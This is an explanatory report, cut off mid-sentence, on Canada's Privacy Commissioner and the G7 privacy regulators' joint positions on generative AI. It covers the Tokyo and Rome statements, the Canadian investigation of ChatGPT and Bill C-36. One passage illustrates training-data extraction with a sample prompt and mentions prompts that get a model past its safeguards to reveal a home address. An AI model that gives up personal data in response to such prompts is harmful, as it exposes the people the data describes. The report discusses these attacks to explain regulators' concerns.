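# Philippe Dufresne and the G7 privacy authorities' work on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

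## The G7 privacy regulators' roundtable and Canada's part in it

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable (G7 DPA Roundtable) is a yearly meeting of the privacy regulators of the European Union and the seven G7 countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. Since 2023 its members have issued joint positions on generative AI, which is trained on large collections of data to produce text, images or other content. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, has represented his country in that work. His office chaired the roundtable's working group on new technologies in 2023 and 2024 and hosted the meetings in 2025.

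A data protection authority (DPA) is an independent public body that supervises how organisations handle personal information. It investigates complaints, explains to companies and government departments what the law requires of them, and advises legislators. Many DPAs can also fine companies or order them to stop what they are doing, but Canada's federal regulator cannot. Most Roundtable members are specialist bodies, but the American member, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a consumer protection and competition agency that brings privacy cases as part of that work. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Membership and outcomes* lists a second American body, the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, among those attending. The French regulator's list, in CNIL's *Membership and outcomes* (2026), includes the FTC as the only American body.

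The Roundtable began during the UK's G7 presidency, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner meets with G7 counterparts to advance global leadership* (2024), and the role of host has moved with the presidency ever since:

- September 2021: Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), United Kingdom, online
- September 2022: Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI), Germany, in Bonn
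- 20–21 June 2023: Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), Japan, in Tokyo
- 10–11 October 2024: Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), Italy, in Rome
- 18–19 June 2025: Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), in Chelsea, Quebec, with a second meeting online on 9–10 December
- 25–26 June 2026: Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France, in Paris

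The FTC will chair the 2027 meeting, as CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* notes.

These meetings carry the G7 name but are separate from the summits. Leaders and ministers speak for governments and can promise new laws or money, while the regulators apply existing laws independently of the government. In June 2025 the leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta, and the regulators met in Quebec later the same week, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada hosts successful meetings* (2025). Their subjects only partly overlap. In 2026 the G7's digital ministers dealt with child safety, semiconductors, AI openness and the resilience of the digital sector, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*. The leaders made a separate commitment on children online, which Canada's Prime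 Minister's Office published as *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026). The regulators met about a week after that and kept to data protection.

The regulators have no guaranteed place in the ministers' work. When the ministers planned a new international body on data flows in 2023, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities wrote in the *G7 DPAs' Communiqué* (2023) that DPAs "must have a key role" in it. A year later, their *Privacy in the age of data* (2024) still stressed the importance of including DPAs.

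### Three lines of work, three kinds of text

Japan's PPC proposed the Roundtable's three "pillars" in 2022, and each has a working group.

The first is data free flow with trust, the G7's aim of letting data cross borders while keeping it protected. The Japanese government proposed the idea in 2019. The working group compares the legal tools companies use to send personal data abroad. In 2024 it compared certification under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a rival certification system. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities reported similar principles on security, transparency and purpose, but notable unresolved differences on enforceability, legal redress and government access to data.

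The Emerging Technologies Working Group covers AI. It has also worked on privacy-enhancing technologies, such as synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones). By 2025, its work included connected home devices and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction).

The third pillar is enforcement cooperation, which the FTC and the PPC chair jointly. It has produced a standard form for requesting information from another regulator, a contact list, and a repository of public enforcement cases that the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities welcomed in their *Communiqué* (2026). These administrative tools are modest, though closer to an actual investigation than anything else the Roundtable produces.

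The Roundtable publishes three main kinds of text. A joint statement gives the members' position on one subject; the first on AI was the 2023 Tokyo statement on generative AI. A communiqué records what members discussed and agreed at a meeting. An action plan lists the coming year's work. Working groups sometimes add technical papers.

The joint statements are not legally binding, so a developer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring one. In *Championing privacy in a digital age* (2025), the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities "encourage" developers to reflect on that year's statement. If a company's conduct also breaches the GDPR, the CNIL can act on it in France, and if it breaches Canadian law, Dufresne can act on it in Canada. Each authority has to open its own case and use the powers its own statute provides. A company's lawyers can still use a joint statement to predict how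 several regulators are inclined to read their laws.

### Dufresne's office and its powers

Dufresne became Privacy Commissioner on 27 June 2022. He was previously Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel of the House of Commons, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Executive Committee* page. As an independent Agent of Parliament, he reports directly to Parliament rather than through a minister. Dufresne (2024) explained in *Remarks at the Canada's Competition Summit 2024* that he oversees two statutes. The Privacy Act covers federal government institutions, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers the private sector, including the companies that build and sell AI.

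Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000) gives Dufresne strong powers to investigate a company but weak powers to make it change. When investigating a complaint, he may summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and compel a company to produce records, to the same extent as a superior court. He may also enter business premises (but not homes), interview people there in private and copy documents.

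The Commissioner's powers are weaker once an investigation ends. He can recommend changes or sign a compliance agreement with the company, under which he agrees not to go to court over the same matter as long as the company complies. If it does not, the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* lets him ask a court for an order. He can audit a company that he reasonably suspects of a breach, but an audit also ends in recommendations. The law firm Blakes, in *Third Time's the Charm*, describes the Commissioner as largely an ombudsman with no power to order compliance. BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* reports that Dufresne himself has complained that he can neither fine companies nor issue orders to them.

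PIPEDA also lets Dufresne share information from an investigation with a foreign regulator only under a written arrangement that keeps it confidential, limits it to what is necessary and restricts its use to the original purpose. A Roundtable communiqué does not meet these conditions, so practical cooperation depends on agreements between pairs of regulators. Dufresne signed an updated agreement with the ICO in September 2025. The two offices had jointly investigated a data breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe earlier that year.

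Bill C-36, which the Canadian government introduced on 15 June 2026, would transfer oversight of private-sector privacy from Dufresne to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission with power to issue orders and penalties. In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*, Dufresne (2026) welcomed the stronger powers and noted, without comment, that another body would hold them. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, objects that the Commissioner would keep only the public-sector statute and that privacy would become an adjunct of the government's AI and digital file. In September 2026 the bill still depended on the autumn session of Parliament, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. If it passes, Canada will have to decide who represents it at the Roundtable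 when the subject is a private AI developer.

In January 2024 Dufresne set three priorities for his office up to 2027. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Trust, innovation, and protecting the fundamental right to privacy* (2024) lists them as protecting privacy "with maximum impact", addressing technological change with a focus on AI, and championing children's privacy. AI and children are also the subjects of the Roundtable's best-known statements. This overlap is weak evidence of Canadian influence, because the other regulators were dealing with the same products at the same time.

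### What each of Canada's roles allows

Canada has held several positions in this work, and they carry different amounts of control.

The OPC can argue over the wording of a text and choose whether to sign it, but it cannot impose wording on the other members. Signing does not oblige it to open or close any case in Canada.

The chair of the Emerging Technologies Working Group has more say over what the group works on and how it proceeds. In Tokyo, Dufresne reported to the full Roundtable on the group's progress, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC)'s *G7 data protection and privacy authorities issue a joint statement* (2023). Other members also lead projects. While Canada held the chair, the UK's ICO led a case study on synthetic data, the OPC led a paper on terminology, and the Garante and the OPC together led the 2024 statement on AI and children. By June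 2025 the chair had passed to the ICO, so the ICO directed the group's work on agentic AI in Canada's host year.

A host runs the meeting and shapes its programme, but it cannot turn its own views into the group's. For 2025, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada brought in the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the quantum computing expert Martin Laforest, whose remarks appear on its *G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable* page. At the 2026 Paris meeting, the CNIL, as host, presented a compendium of regulators' approaches to smart glasses. The G7 authorities took note of it and discussed it, but the CNIL does not list it among the documents the meeting adopted.

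Outside the G7, Dufresne chairs the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of privacy regulators, whose members elected him in September 2025 for a two-year term. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada elected to lead international forum* (2025), the Assembly has more than 130 member authorities, and he is the first Canadian commissioner to chair it since it began in 1979.

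The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024) gives the chair limited powers. The chair presides over the Assembly and its executive committee, represents the Assembly in public, supervises its secretariat and tries to bring the committee to consensus. If that fails, the committee decides by majority. Members vote on resolutions. For urgent statements between annual meetings, members have 14 days to opt out or abstain, and if more than 10 per cent do so, the statement cannot carry the Assembly's name. If 130 members could each respond separately, 14 of them could block a statement that the chair wanted. Members who still want to publish it may do so jointly in their own names.

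At the Roundtable in Paris, Dufresne represented the Assembly as its chair, while his office sat as Canada's member.

### The 2024 paper on de-identification

*Reducing identifiability in cross-national perspective* (2024) is a terminology paper from a working group of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities. It compares how their laws define anonymisation, pseudonymisation and de-identification, which are all ways of making data harder to trace to a person.

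Suppose a clinic's record for Marie Tremblay lists her date of birth, 4 March 1981, and her postal code, and shows that she has asthma. The clinic pseudonymises the record if it replaces her name with the code 0417 and keeps the list matching codes to names in a separate, secured file. Anyone with the list can restore her name. The clinic anonymises its data if it destroys the individual records and keeps only a total, such as 212 patients in their forties with asthma, because no entry about Marie is left to trace. Under the GDPR, the coded record is still personal data, with all the duties that follow, but the total is not.

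"De-identified" has different legal meanings in Quebec and the United States. Quebec's privacy laws require only that the data no longer identify a person directly, and they still treat the result as personal information. The American privacy rule for health data is stricter. It requires that there be no reasonable basis to believe the information could identify someone, and it no longer protects data that meets this standard. Marie's coded record, which still includes her birth date and postal code, could count as de-identified in Quebec, where the law would still cover it, but it would probably fail the American test.

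Even the standard for anonymisation varies between jurisdictions. Quebec and Japan require it to be irreversible, while the GDPR does not expressly do so, and several regulators accept that a small risk of re-identification will remain. The ICO considers that the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. The law firm Freshfields describes a similar test, based on the means of identifying people that are reasonably available to whoever holds the data.

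These definitions can determine whether privacy law applies to the data a company collects to train an AI model. A developer generally needs no consent or other legal ground to train on anonymous records, but privacy duties still apply to pseudonymised ones, even if no engineer ever sees a name. A developer that pools health records from Quebec, Japan and the United States cannot anonymise them to one jurisdiction's standard and assume that they meet the others'. Deleting names from text collected on the web is also unlikely to make it anonymous, since a post about a rare illness in a small town may still identify its author.

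The paper describes these differences but does not resolve them. The regulators wrote that it was not compliance guidance and referred organisations with questions to their national authority. They saw opportunities for harmonisation, including cooperation on how to interpret existing rules. Canada's entry showed how far off harmonisation was, because federal law had no definition of de-identification in force and the one the OPC's team could cite came from a bill that later lapsed.

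## The 2023 Tokyo statement: existing privacy law applies to generative AI

When the Roundtable met in Tokyo in June 2023, ChatGPT had been public for almost seven months, and several members had already taken action against its developer, OpenAI. In March the Garante ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. In May Dufresne opened a joint investigation with provincial commissioners, and in June the PPC sent a warning letter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023), an account of a conference held the day after the meeting, describes all three actions.

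The members published their common position on 21 June as the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023). Its central claim fills one sentence: current law applies to generative AI products and uses, even while governments are still developing laws specific to AI. The regulators gave no extended argument for this, but the rest of the text supplies most of the steps:

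1. Generative AI handles personal information at three stages: in the datasets that developers use to train and test a model, in people's exchanges with the tool, and in the content it produces.
2. Privacy law covers organisations that handle personal information, whatever technology they use.
3. A company that builds or offers generative AI therefore has duties under privacy law now, before any AI statute exists.

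The first premise is a matter of fact, and OpenAI later conceded it. The second depends on the wording of each country's statutes, and the regulators cited none. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, told the conference that "AI is not a law-free zone" and that existing American laws covered AI just as they covered social media. The conclusion is only that developers have duties under existing law, which they may or may not have breached.

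### The eight concerns

The regulators listed eight areas in which they saw risks:

- **Legal authority:** developers need a lawful ground for using personal information at each of the three stages, particularly information about children.
- **Security:** developers should protect models against attacks that extract personal information or defeat privacy safeguards.
- **Accuracy and fairness:** personal information in a tool's output should be accurate, complete and up to date, and should not have discriminatory or unlawful effects.
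- **Transparency:** companies should be open about how their tools work, especially where the tools help to make decisions about people.
- **Technical documentation:** developers should keep records throughout development that allow someone to assess compliance.
- **Individual rights:** people should be able to see, correct and erase their information, and to refuse solely automated decisions with significant effects.
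- **Accountability:** responsibility should be clear along the supply chain, for instance when one company builds its model on another's.
- **Limited collection:** developers should collect only the personal data necessary for a specified task.

The security concern arises from the way language models learn. A model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next word in its training text. The model does not keep a copy of that text, but it may learn to reproduce a passage word for word if the passage occurs many times. An attacker who types "Marie Tremblay's phone number is" could then receive her real number. The regulators were also worried about attacks on the model's safeguards, such as a prompt that gets a model to give a home address it has been trained to withhold.

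Correction and erasure are difficult for the same reason. A clinic that has the wrong birth date for Marie can change one field in a database, but no single weight in a language model holds her birth date. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that each training step builds on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one piece of data spreads across the weights and nobody can isolate it afterwards (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). Instead, OpenAI puts a person's verified details on a blocklist, uses filters to catch them in prompts and answers, and removes them from future training runs, but the old information still influences the existing model.

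The principle of limited collection is the hardest to apply to generative AI. A payroll company can say which data it needs to pay someone, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that almost any text is useful. The G7 regulators did not say how narrowly a developer must define its task.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities called on developers to follow privacy by design (building in privacy protection from the start) and to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, which analyzes a project's privacy risks and how to reduce them. The authorities also said developers should make sure that businesses using their models can meet their own privacy obligations.

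### The Italian suspension and Dufresne's part in Tokyo

The statement cited the Italian case as an example of enforcement that had already changed a product. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, the Garante's vice-president, described the case at the conference. The Garante had found that OpenAI was not transparent enough about how it used personal data, had no clear legal ground for using it, gave people no adequate way to exercise their rights, and had weak age checks. It lifted the order after OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave users an easier way to keep their data out of training, and let people request deletion of inaccurate information. OpenAI offered deletion because, it said, it was technically unable to correct errors. The Garante's investigation remained open.

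The G7 regulators concluded that close communication between companies and data protection authorities can contribute to responsible products. This is a generous reading of the Italian case, in which the company and the regulator talked after the regulator had ordered the company to stop.

Dufresne made a similar appeal in the announcement from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. He argued that contact at the design stage "would mitigate or even eliminate some of the privacy risks" of AI, though the versions of ChatGPT then in use were already past that stage. He also reported for the Emerging Technologies Working Group and took part in a panel on AI and privacy-enhancing technologies.

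At the conference the next day he said that privacy "must be treated as a fundamental right". He argued that other rights in a democracy, including freedom of expression, depend on it. Regulators can use this argument to resist treating privacy as a mere obstacle to useful technology, but they must still decide what to do when a limit on the use of data also restricts expression, a problem his office later faced in the OpenAI case.

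Neither the statement nor the Canadian announcement names a drafter. As the working group's chair, the OPC may well have contributed, but it claimed the lead only for the group's work on de-identification and anonymisation.

### The ChatGPT investigation

The OPC announced its investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. The investigation began with a complaint that the company had used someone's personal information without consent. In May the OPC closed that complaint and started a broader investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. On 6 May 2026 they published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the case began.

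The case is a good test of the Tokyo claim, but it is not evidence of the statement's influence. It opened before the Tokyo meeting, and the Canadian regulators' analysis of the seven issues they investigated cites their own generative AI principles of December 2023 and work by the EU's data protection board, but not the G7 statement. The two lists overlap because both rest on older privacy principles.

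OpenAI disputed that Canadian law applied to all of its conduct, arguing that it had no establishment or employees in Canada before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and that the privacy statutes did not cover answers people generated for personal use. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners rejected both arguments. They reasoned that OpenAI's work before the release was connected to Canada because the company had trained its models partly on information about people there. They also reasoned that the personal-use exemption protects individuals and did not apply to OpenAI, which was running a business.

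OpenAI also suggested that the statutes might not suit technologies whose developers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they use. The regulators replied that the laws were technology-neutral and that only legislators could change them. On the regulators' reading of the law, the second premise of the Tokyo argument holds in Canada.

On the merits, most of the Tokyo concerns turned into findings against the company:

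| Tokyo concern | Canadian finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | No valid consent for training on scraped data; Quebec found that OpenAI had not documented notice or consent |
| Limited collection | Acceptable purpose, but overbroad collection from the web and licensed datasets |
| Accuracy | Inadequate warnings, and no general test of accuracy about people; no finding under Quebec law |
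| Transparency | Description of the training sources too vague; no finding under Quebec law |
| Individual rights | Inadequate access, correction and deletion |
| Accountability | Release before OpenAI had measured accuracy about people or adopted a retention policy |
| Security | Not a separate issue in the investigation |
| Technical documentation | No separate finding, though OpenAI had left dataset construction out of its GPT-4 technical report |

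The regulators also faulted OpenAI for having no schedule for deleting raw web data, a subject missing from the Tokyo list.

The finding on overcollection concerned material that OpenAI had not filtered out of its training data. More than 99 per cent of its pre-training data came from publicly accessible sources, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The company removed pornographic and pirated material and, for GPT-4, sites that compile information about individuals. It did not screen out social media or websites aimed at children. Because OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, they had to infer what the data contained. They concluded that it must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children.

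In OpenAI's own tests in nine subject areas, GPT-4 scored roughly 70 to 80 per cent for accuracy, and GPT-3.5 scored about 19 percentage points lower. The company objected that these tests did not measure overall accuracy or accuracy about people, but it had no general test of the latter. The regulators did not demand perfect answers. Users need to know how far they can rely on what they read, because a mistake matters more in an assessment of a job applicant than in a wedding speech. ChatGPT's standing warning was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a user could check.

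Access was poor even for account holders, because some of their exported data came in files that took technical skill to read. For training data, OpenAI would provide information only if it could link it directly and uniquely to the person, for example through an email address or telephone number. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared in the data. The same condition applied to correction and deletion, so a person who found a false statement about themselves might not be able to get it blocked.

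### Scraped public posts

Suppose a woman wrote on an open forum in 2011 about her brother's depression, and OpenAI later collected the post to train GPT-3.5. She chose to publish the post, but not for that purpose, and her brother had no say in its publication or its use in training.

OpenAI said it had implied consent to use such material, meaning consent inferred from the circumstances. It argued that AI has benefits and needs large amounts of text, and that finding and notifying everyone mentioned in that text was impossible. It also said that it published notices, offered an opt-out and did not build profiles of individuals. It cited an Alberta court's finding that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index what they write.

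The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the information was sensitive, which generally calls for express consent. People who had posted years earlier could not have expected companies to use their words for a technology they had never heard of. An opt-out is of little use to someone who does not know about the training. A search engine leads readers to an existing page, where the author can still edit or delete the post, whereas ChatGPT can generate new and possibly false statements. When a post was about someone other than its author, there was no basis for assuming that person had agreed.

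These laws exempt some "publicly available" information from consent requirements, but their regulations define the term narrowly. Under the federal rules, a social media post does not qualify even if anyone can read it. Litigation over the scope of the provincial exemptions was still pending when the regulators reported.

The same three regulators also found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training on users' chats. Until April 2024, users who opted out through their account settings had to give up their chat history. The regulators called this a deceptive design.

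### Why the outcomes differed

The regulators agreed that the early models had broken the law, but disagreed on whether OpenAI had since corrected the violations. The OPC found the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that it was justified and that OpenAI's changes would settle it if carried out. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators found it well-founded and unresolved.

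The most important change for the OPC was a new filter that masks names, telephone numbers and other identifiers before training. OpenAI reported that, after some tuning, the filter found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information in a public set of synthetic test texts. The company had also retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and had used the new safeguards throughout its current models' training.

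The OPC also reasoned that the public had become familiar with generative AI and better understood how companies train it. PIPEDA allows implied consent without defining it in detail, and the office read the law flexibly, weighing privacy against freedom of expression and business needs. It concluded that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models as long as it significantly reduced the risks.

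That conclusion is open to question. The woman who posts on a forum today may be more aware of how her posts could be used, but greater public awareness does little for the brother who never posted anything. The OPC acknowledged that some information of this kind would remain and accepted that it might be a small part. It relied on OpenAI's own evaluations of the filter's performance. If the filter missed even 1 or 2 per cent of identifiers, 10 to 20 million would remain in a dataset that started with a billion. OpenAI also still collects and keeps the unfiltered data, so the filter limits what its models are trained on more than what the company collects.

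The British Columbia and Alberta regulators could not apply this reasoning as easily, because their statutes specify when an organisation may infer consent. One way requires that the person voluntarily gave the organisation the information for the purpose in question, and another requires notice and a reasonable chance to decline. The forum user gave her post to the forum, and OpenAI never notified her or her brother. Better filtering would not change either fact. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's overview, the two provincial regulators stated that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data. In the full report, they were more cautious and declined to rule on later models they had not examined.

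Quebec's privacy regulator considered the complaints about purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but those about consent and retention unresolved. It also applied a rule, in force since September 2023, that requires the most protective privacy settings by default. ChatGPT's default settings broke that rule because they allowed training on users' chats.

### How much the Tokyo claim settles

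Saying that existing law applies across the G7 doesn't settle whether a developer may train on public posts, because even similar laws can lead to different results. In the Canadian case, the federal, British Columbia and Alberta laws officially counted as "substantially similar", yet the same facts produced different results on implied consent. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, wrote that this was where "the wheels start to wobble" on joint investigations.

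The claim that existing law applies still meant that developers could not defend waiting for AI legislation before dealing with privacy. What it required in practice had to be worked out in individual cases. Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, repeated that current laws apply to AI but said the case reinforced the need to modernise them. Quebec's rule on default settings, a recent amendment, shows what more specific wording can add.

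The three years the case took are harder to defend. By the time the regulators reported, OpenAI had retired both models and released several successors, up to GPT-5.5, that the regulators had not tested. The public waited until 2026 for the findings, although the regulators had begun early and Dufresne said in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) that they had "identified emerging privacy issues early". In Italy, OpenAI made its first changes within three months of the Garante's order. The Garante could halt the processing at once, which Dufresne has no power to do.

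The Canadian case went deeper than the first Italian measures, and OpenAI made many of its changes before the final report. These changes included the filter, a formal retention policy and web search that shows its sources. OpenAI also began publishing tests of its models' accuracy about people. In one, several models averaged 41 per cent accuracy without web access. In a later test, which asked for biographies of notable people, a GPT-5 model had an error rate of 3.7 per cent without web access and 1 per cent with it. These results are limited evidence of accuracy about private individuals, who appear less often in training data.

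It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the Canadian investigation. OpenAI rejected most of the findings, other regulators were pressing it at the same time, and it had commercial reasons to want fewer errors. The link is clearer for the commitments OpenAI made after discussions with the four offices, listed in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI agreed that within three months it would warn people without accounts, before their first prompt, that it may use their chats for training. It also agreed to make exported data easier to read within six months. It must send the regulators quarterly progress reports until it has met every commitment.

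## Rome 2024 and Canada's 2025 host year: who should oversee AI, and does privacy help innovation?

After addressing AI developers in Tokyo, the regulators turned in Rome, in October 2024, to governments, some of which were still deciding who would enforce new AI laws. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), they argued that just as companies should build privacy into AI from the start, data protection authorities "by design, must be included" in the governance of AI. They also asked policymakers for enough staff and money to do the work.

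The regulators gave four main reasons: personal data is central to AI, data protection authorities have experience with it, they are independent, and they can act both when a developer builds a system and when someone uses it.

The claim about personal data holds for chatbots, facial recognition and most software that makes decisions about people. It is weaker for AI in general. Early in the text, the regulators wrote that "many" AI technologies process personal data, but by the end they placed personal data "at the core of AI development" without that limit. An AI system that misjudges a flood or helps someone design a pathogen can do serious harm without using personal data, and a privacy regulator would have little authority over it.

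The regulators also noted that AI can expose people to bias even when it does not process their own data. Suppose a city uses a model trained on residents' phone locations to decide which bus routes to cut. Elderly people without phones are missing from the data, so the city cuts the route they rely on. A DPA can ask whether the city had the right to use the phone records. But this harm is a weaker reason to give the job of regulating AI to a privacy regulator than it is to regulate AI at all, because the people who lost their bus have no record to see, correct or erase.

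The authorities' experience is better evidence. By 2024 G7 authorities had examined AI in facial recognition, tax enforcement, workplaces and schools. Some had also helped run sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. In 2023 the CNIL set up a department that included computer and data scientists, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and French law made the CNIL the supervisory authority for AI at the 2024 Olympics. But none of the examples in the Rome text involves testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack.

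Independence matters because a regulator that answers to a minister may hesitate to act against government departments or a company the government wants to attract. This is a good reason to keep AI enforcement out of a ministry, but not to choose DPAs in particular, since a legislature could create an independent AI regulator instead.

The last claim was that DPAs can address problems at their source, "before the technology is deployed at scale". They have authority over training data as well as finished products, but in the ChatGPT cases they used it only after the product's release.

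These reasons justify a role for DPAs wherever AI handles personal data. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities went somewhat further, describing a system in which DPAs would cooperate with competition, communications and consumer regulators and be "at the forefront". That is reasonable for software that screens job applicants, but much less so for a model that could help design a pathogen.

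### Canada's AI bill and Bill C-36

Dufresne had made a similar case at the Tokyo conference in June 2023, saying that "the DPAs need to be front and center" in AI governance. Canada's Parliament was then debating an AI bill that gave enforcement to a government ministry. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Dufresne said the ministry would coordinate with his office and the competition, media and human rights regulators. He had recommended that the bill make privacy a key principle.

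The proposed law was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new private-sector privacy law. AIDA dealt with risks of harm and biased output. The law firm Torkin Manes notes that the act would have required companies to document how they reduced those risks, describe their systems in plain language and give notice when a system was likely to cause material harm. Bill C-27 died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*, so the ministry never took on the role.

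Bill C-36 is the third attempt in six years to reform the federal private-sector law, according to the law firm Fasken (2026). The government left AIDA out of the bill, but another firm, Gowling WLG, says it contains rules on automated decision-making. Its penalties would reach $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and $25 million or 5 per cent for certain offences. AI harms that involve no personal data would still be left to other laws.

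The new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector privacy from Dufresne. Cabinet would appoint all five members and choose one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. Geist calls this "a serious downgrade in independence", because both houses of Parliament now confirm the Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to them. The new commission would also police harmful online content. Geist knows of no comparable democracy that gives both jobs to one body; the UK, for example, divides them between the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. He also asks whether the change could affect the EU's adequacy finding for Canada, which requires an independent data protection authority and makes it easier for companies to send personal data there from Europe.

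Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, also appeals to independence, arguing in Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026) that Canada needs an independent regulator with strong enforcement powers. But Parliament could give Dufresne's office such powers and keep the commissioner as an Agent of Parliament. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* treats the office's independence and its weak enforcement powers as separate features. The campaign group OpenMedia wants Parliament to amend the bill to strengthen the office in this way. David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, also opposes the transfer, which is described as "unnecessarily risky policy" in the title of his interview on the podcast Law Bytes.

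Stronger powers would raise a problem whichever body held them. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* observes that the new commission would investigate and advise companies and also make quasi-judicial decisions about them. Bill C-27 had proposed a separate tribunal, but Bill C-36 relies on the Federal Court.

Judged by the Rome argument, Bill C-36 has advantages and a serious weakness. It would let the regulator force companies that train AI on personal data to comply, but it would also make the regulator less independent of the government. Dufresne welcomed the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right and its requirement for privacy impact assessments, which could help a regulator find problems before a product is released. He promised to give Parliament his recommendations on the bill.

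Any transfer is probably years away. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that the law might not take effect until about 2030. Until then, Dufresne's office would continue to supervise AI companies under PIPEDA.

### The meeting in Chelsea

Dufresne hosted the regulators on 18 and 19 June 2025 at a heritage house above Meech Lake, in Chelsea, Quebec. The theme was "Championing privacy in a digital age: Collective action today for a trusted tomorrow". Representatives from the OECD and from networks of privacy authorities also took part.

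Dufresne (2025), in *Opening remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, told the meeting, "For innovation to flourish, privacy must be protected." He pointed to the statement on AI and prosperity that the G7 leaders had just issued in Alberta, in which they promised to help small businesses adopt AI that respects personal data and to speed up the use of AI in public services. He also argued that common standards would give companies more consistency across countries, and that "greater consistency means better privacy protection for individuals". Consistency improves protection only if the common standard is strong.

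Dufresne cited the 23andMe investigation as evidence that cooperation was working. He and the UK commissioner had announced its findings the day before. The breach had affected almost 7 million people, including nearly 320,000 Canadians, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The case is good evidence that two regulators can share an investigation, but it was a project of the Canadian and UK offices rather than of the whole Roundtable.

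In excerpts from his remarks that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published, Yoshua Bengio asked how to keep increasingly powerful AI in line with the interests of citizens and democracy. He said that current systems had problems with reliability and trustworthiness, and that researchers were looking for ways to make systems both capable and safe. He argued that no country could manage the risks alone, because both the risks and the benefits are global.

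Martin Laforest described quantum technology as "a complete shift into a new era" rather than a continuation of digital computing. He saw new ways to protect privacy as well as serious threats, and said organisations needed to deploy the solutions immediately. The best-known threat is that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. A thief can copy encrypted medical records now and wait for such a machine, so replacing the encryption after it arrives would not protect those records.

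Privacy regulators can act on Laforest's warning under existing law, because organisations must already protect the data they hold. Bengio's concern is largely outside the regulators' remit, because a powerful AI system could act against its users' interests without breaching any privacy law. The regulators' joint statement the next day did not address that risk.

### The economic case for privacy

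The first half of that statement, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy* (2025), is an economic argument in four steps:

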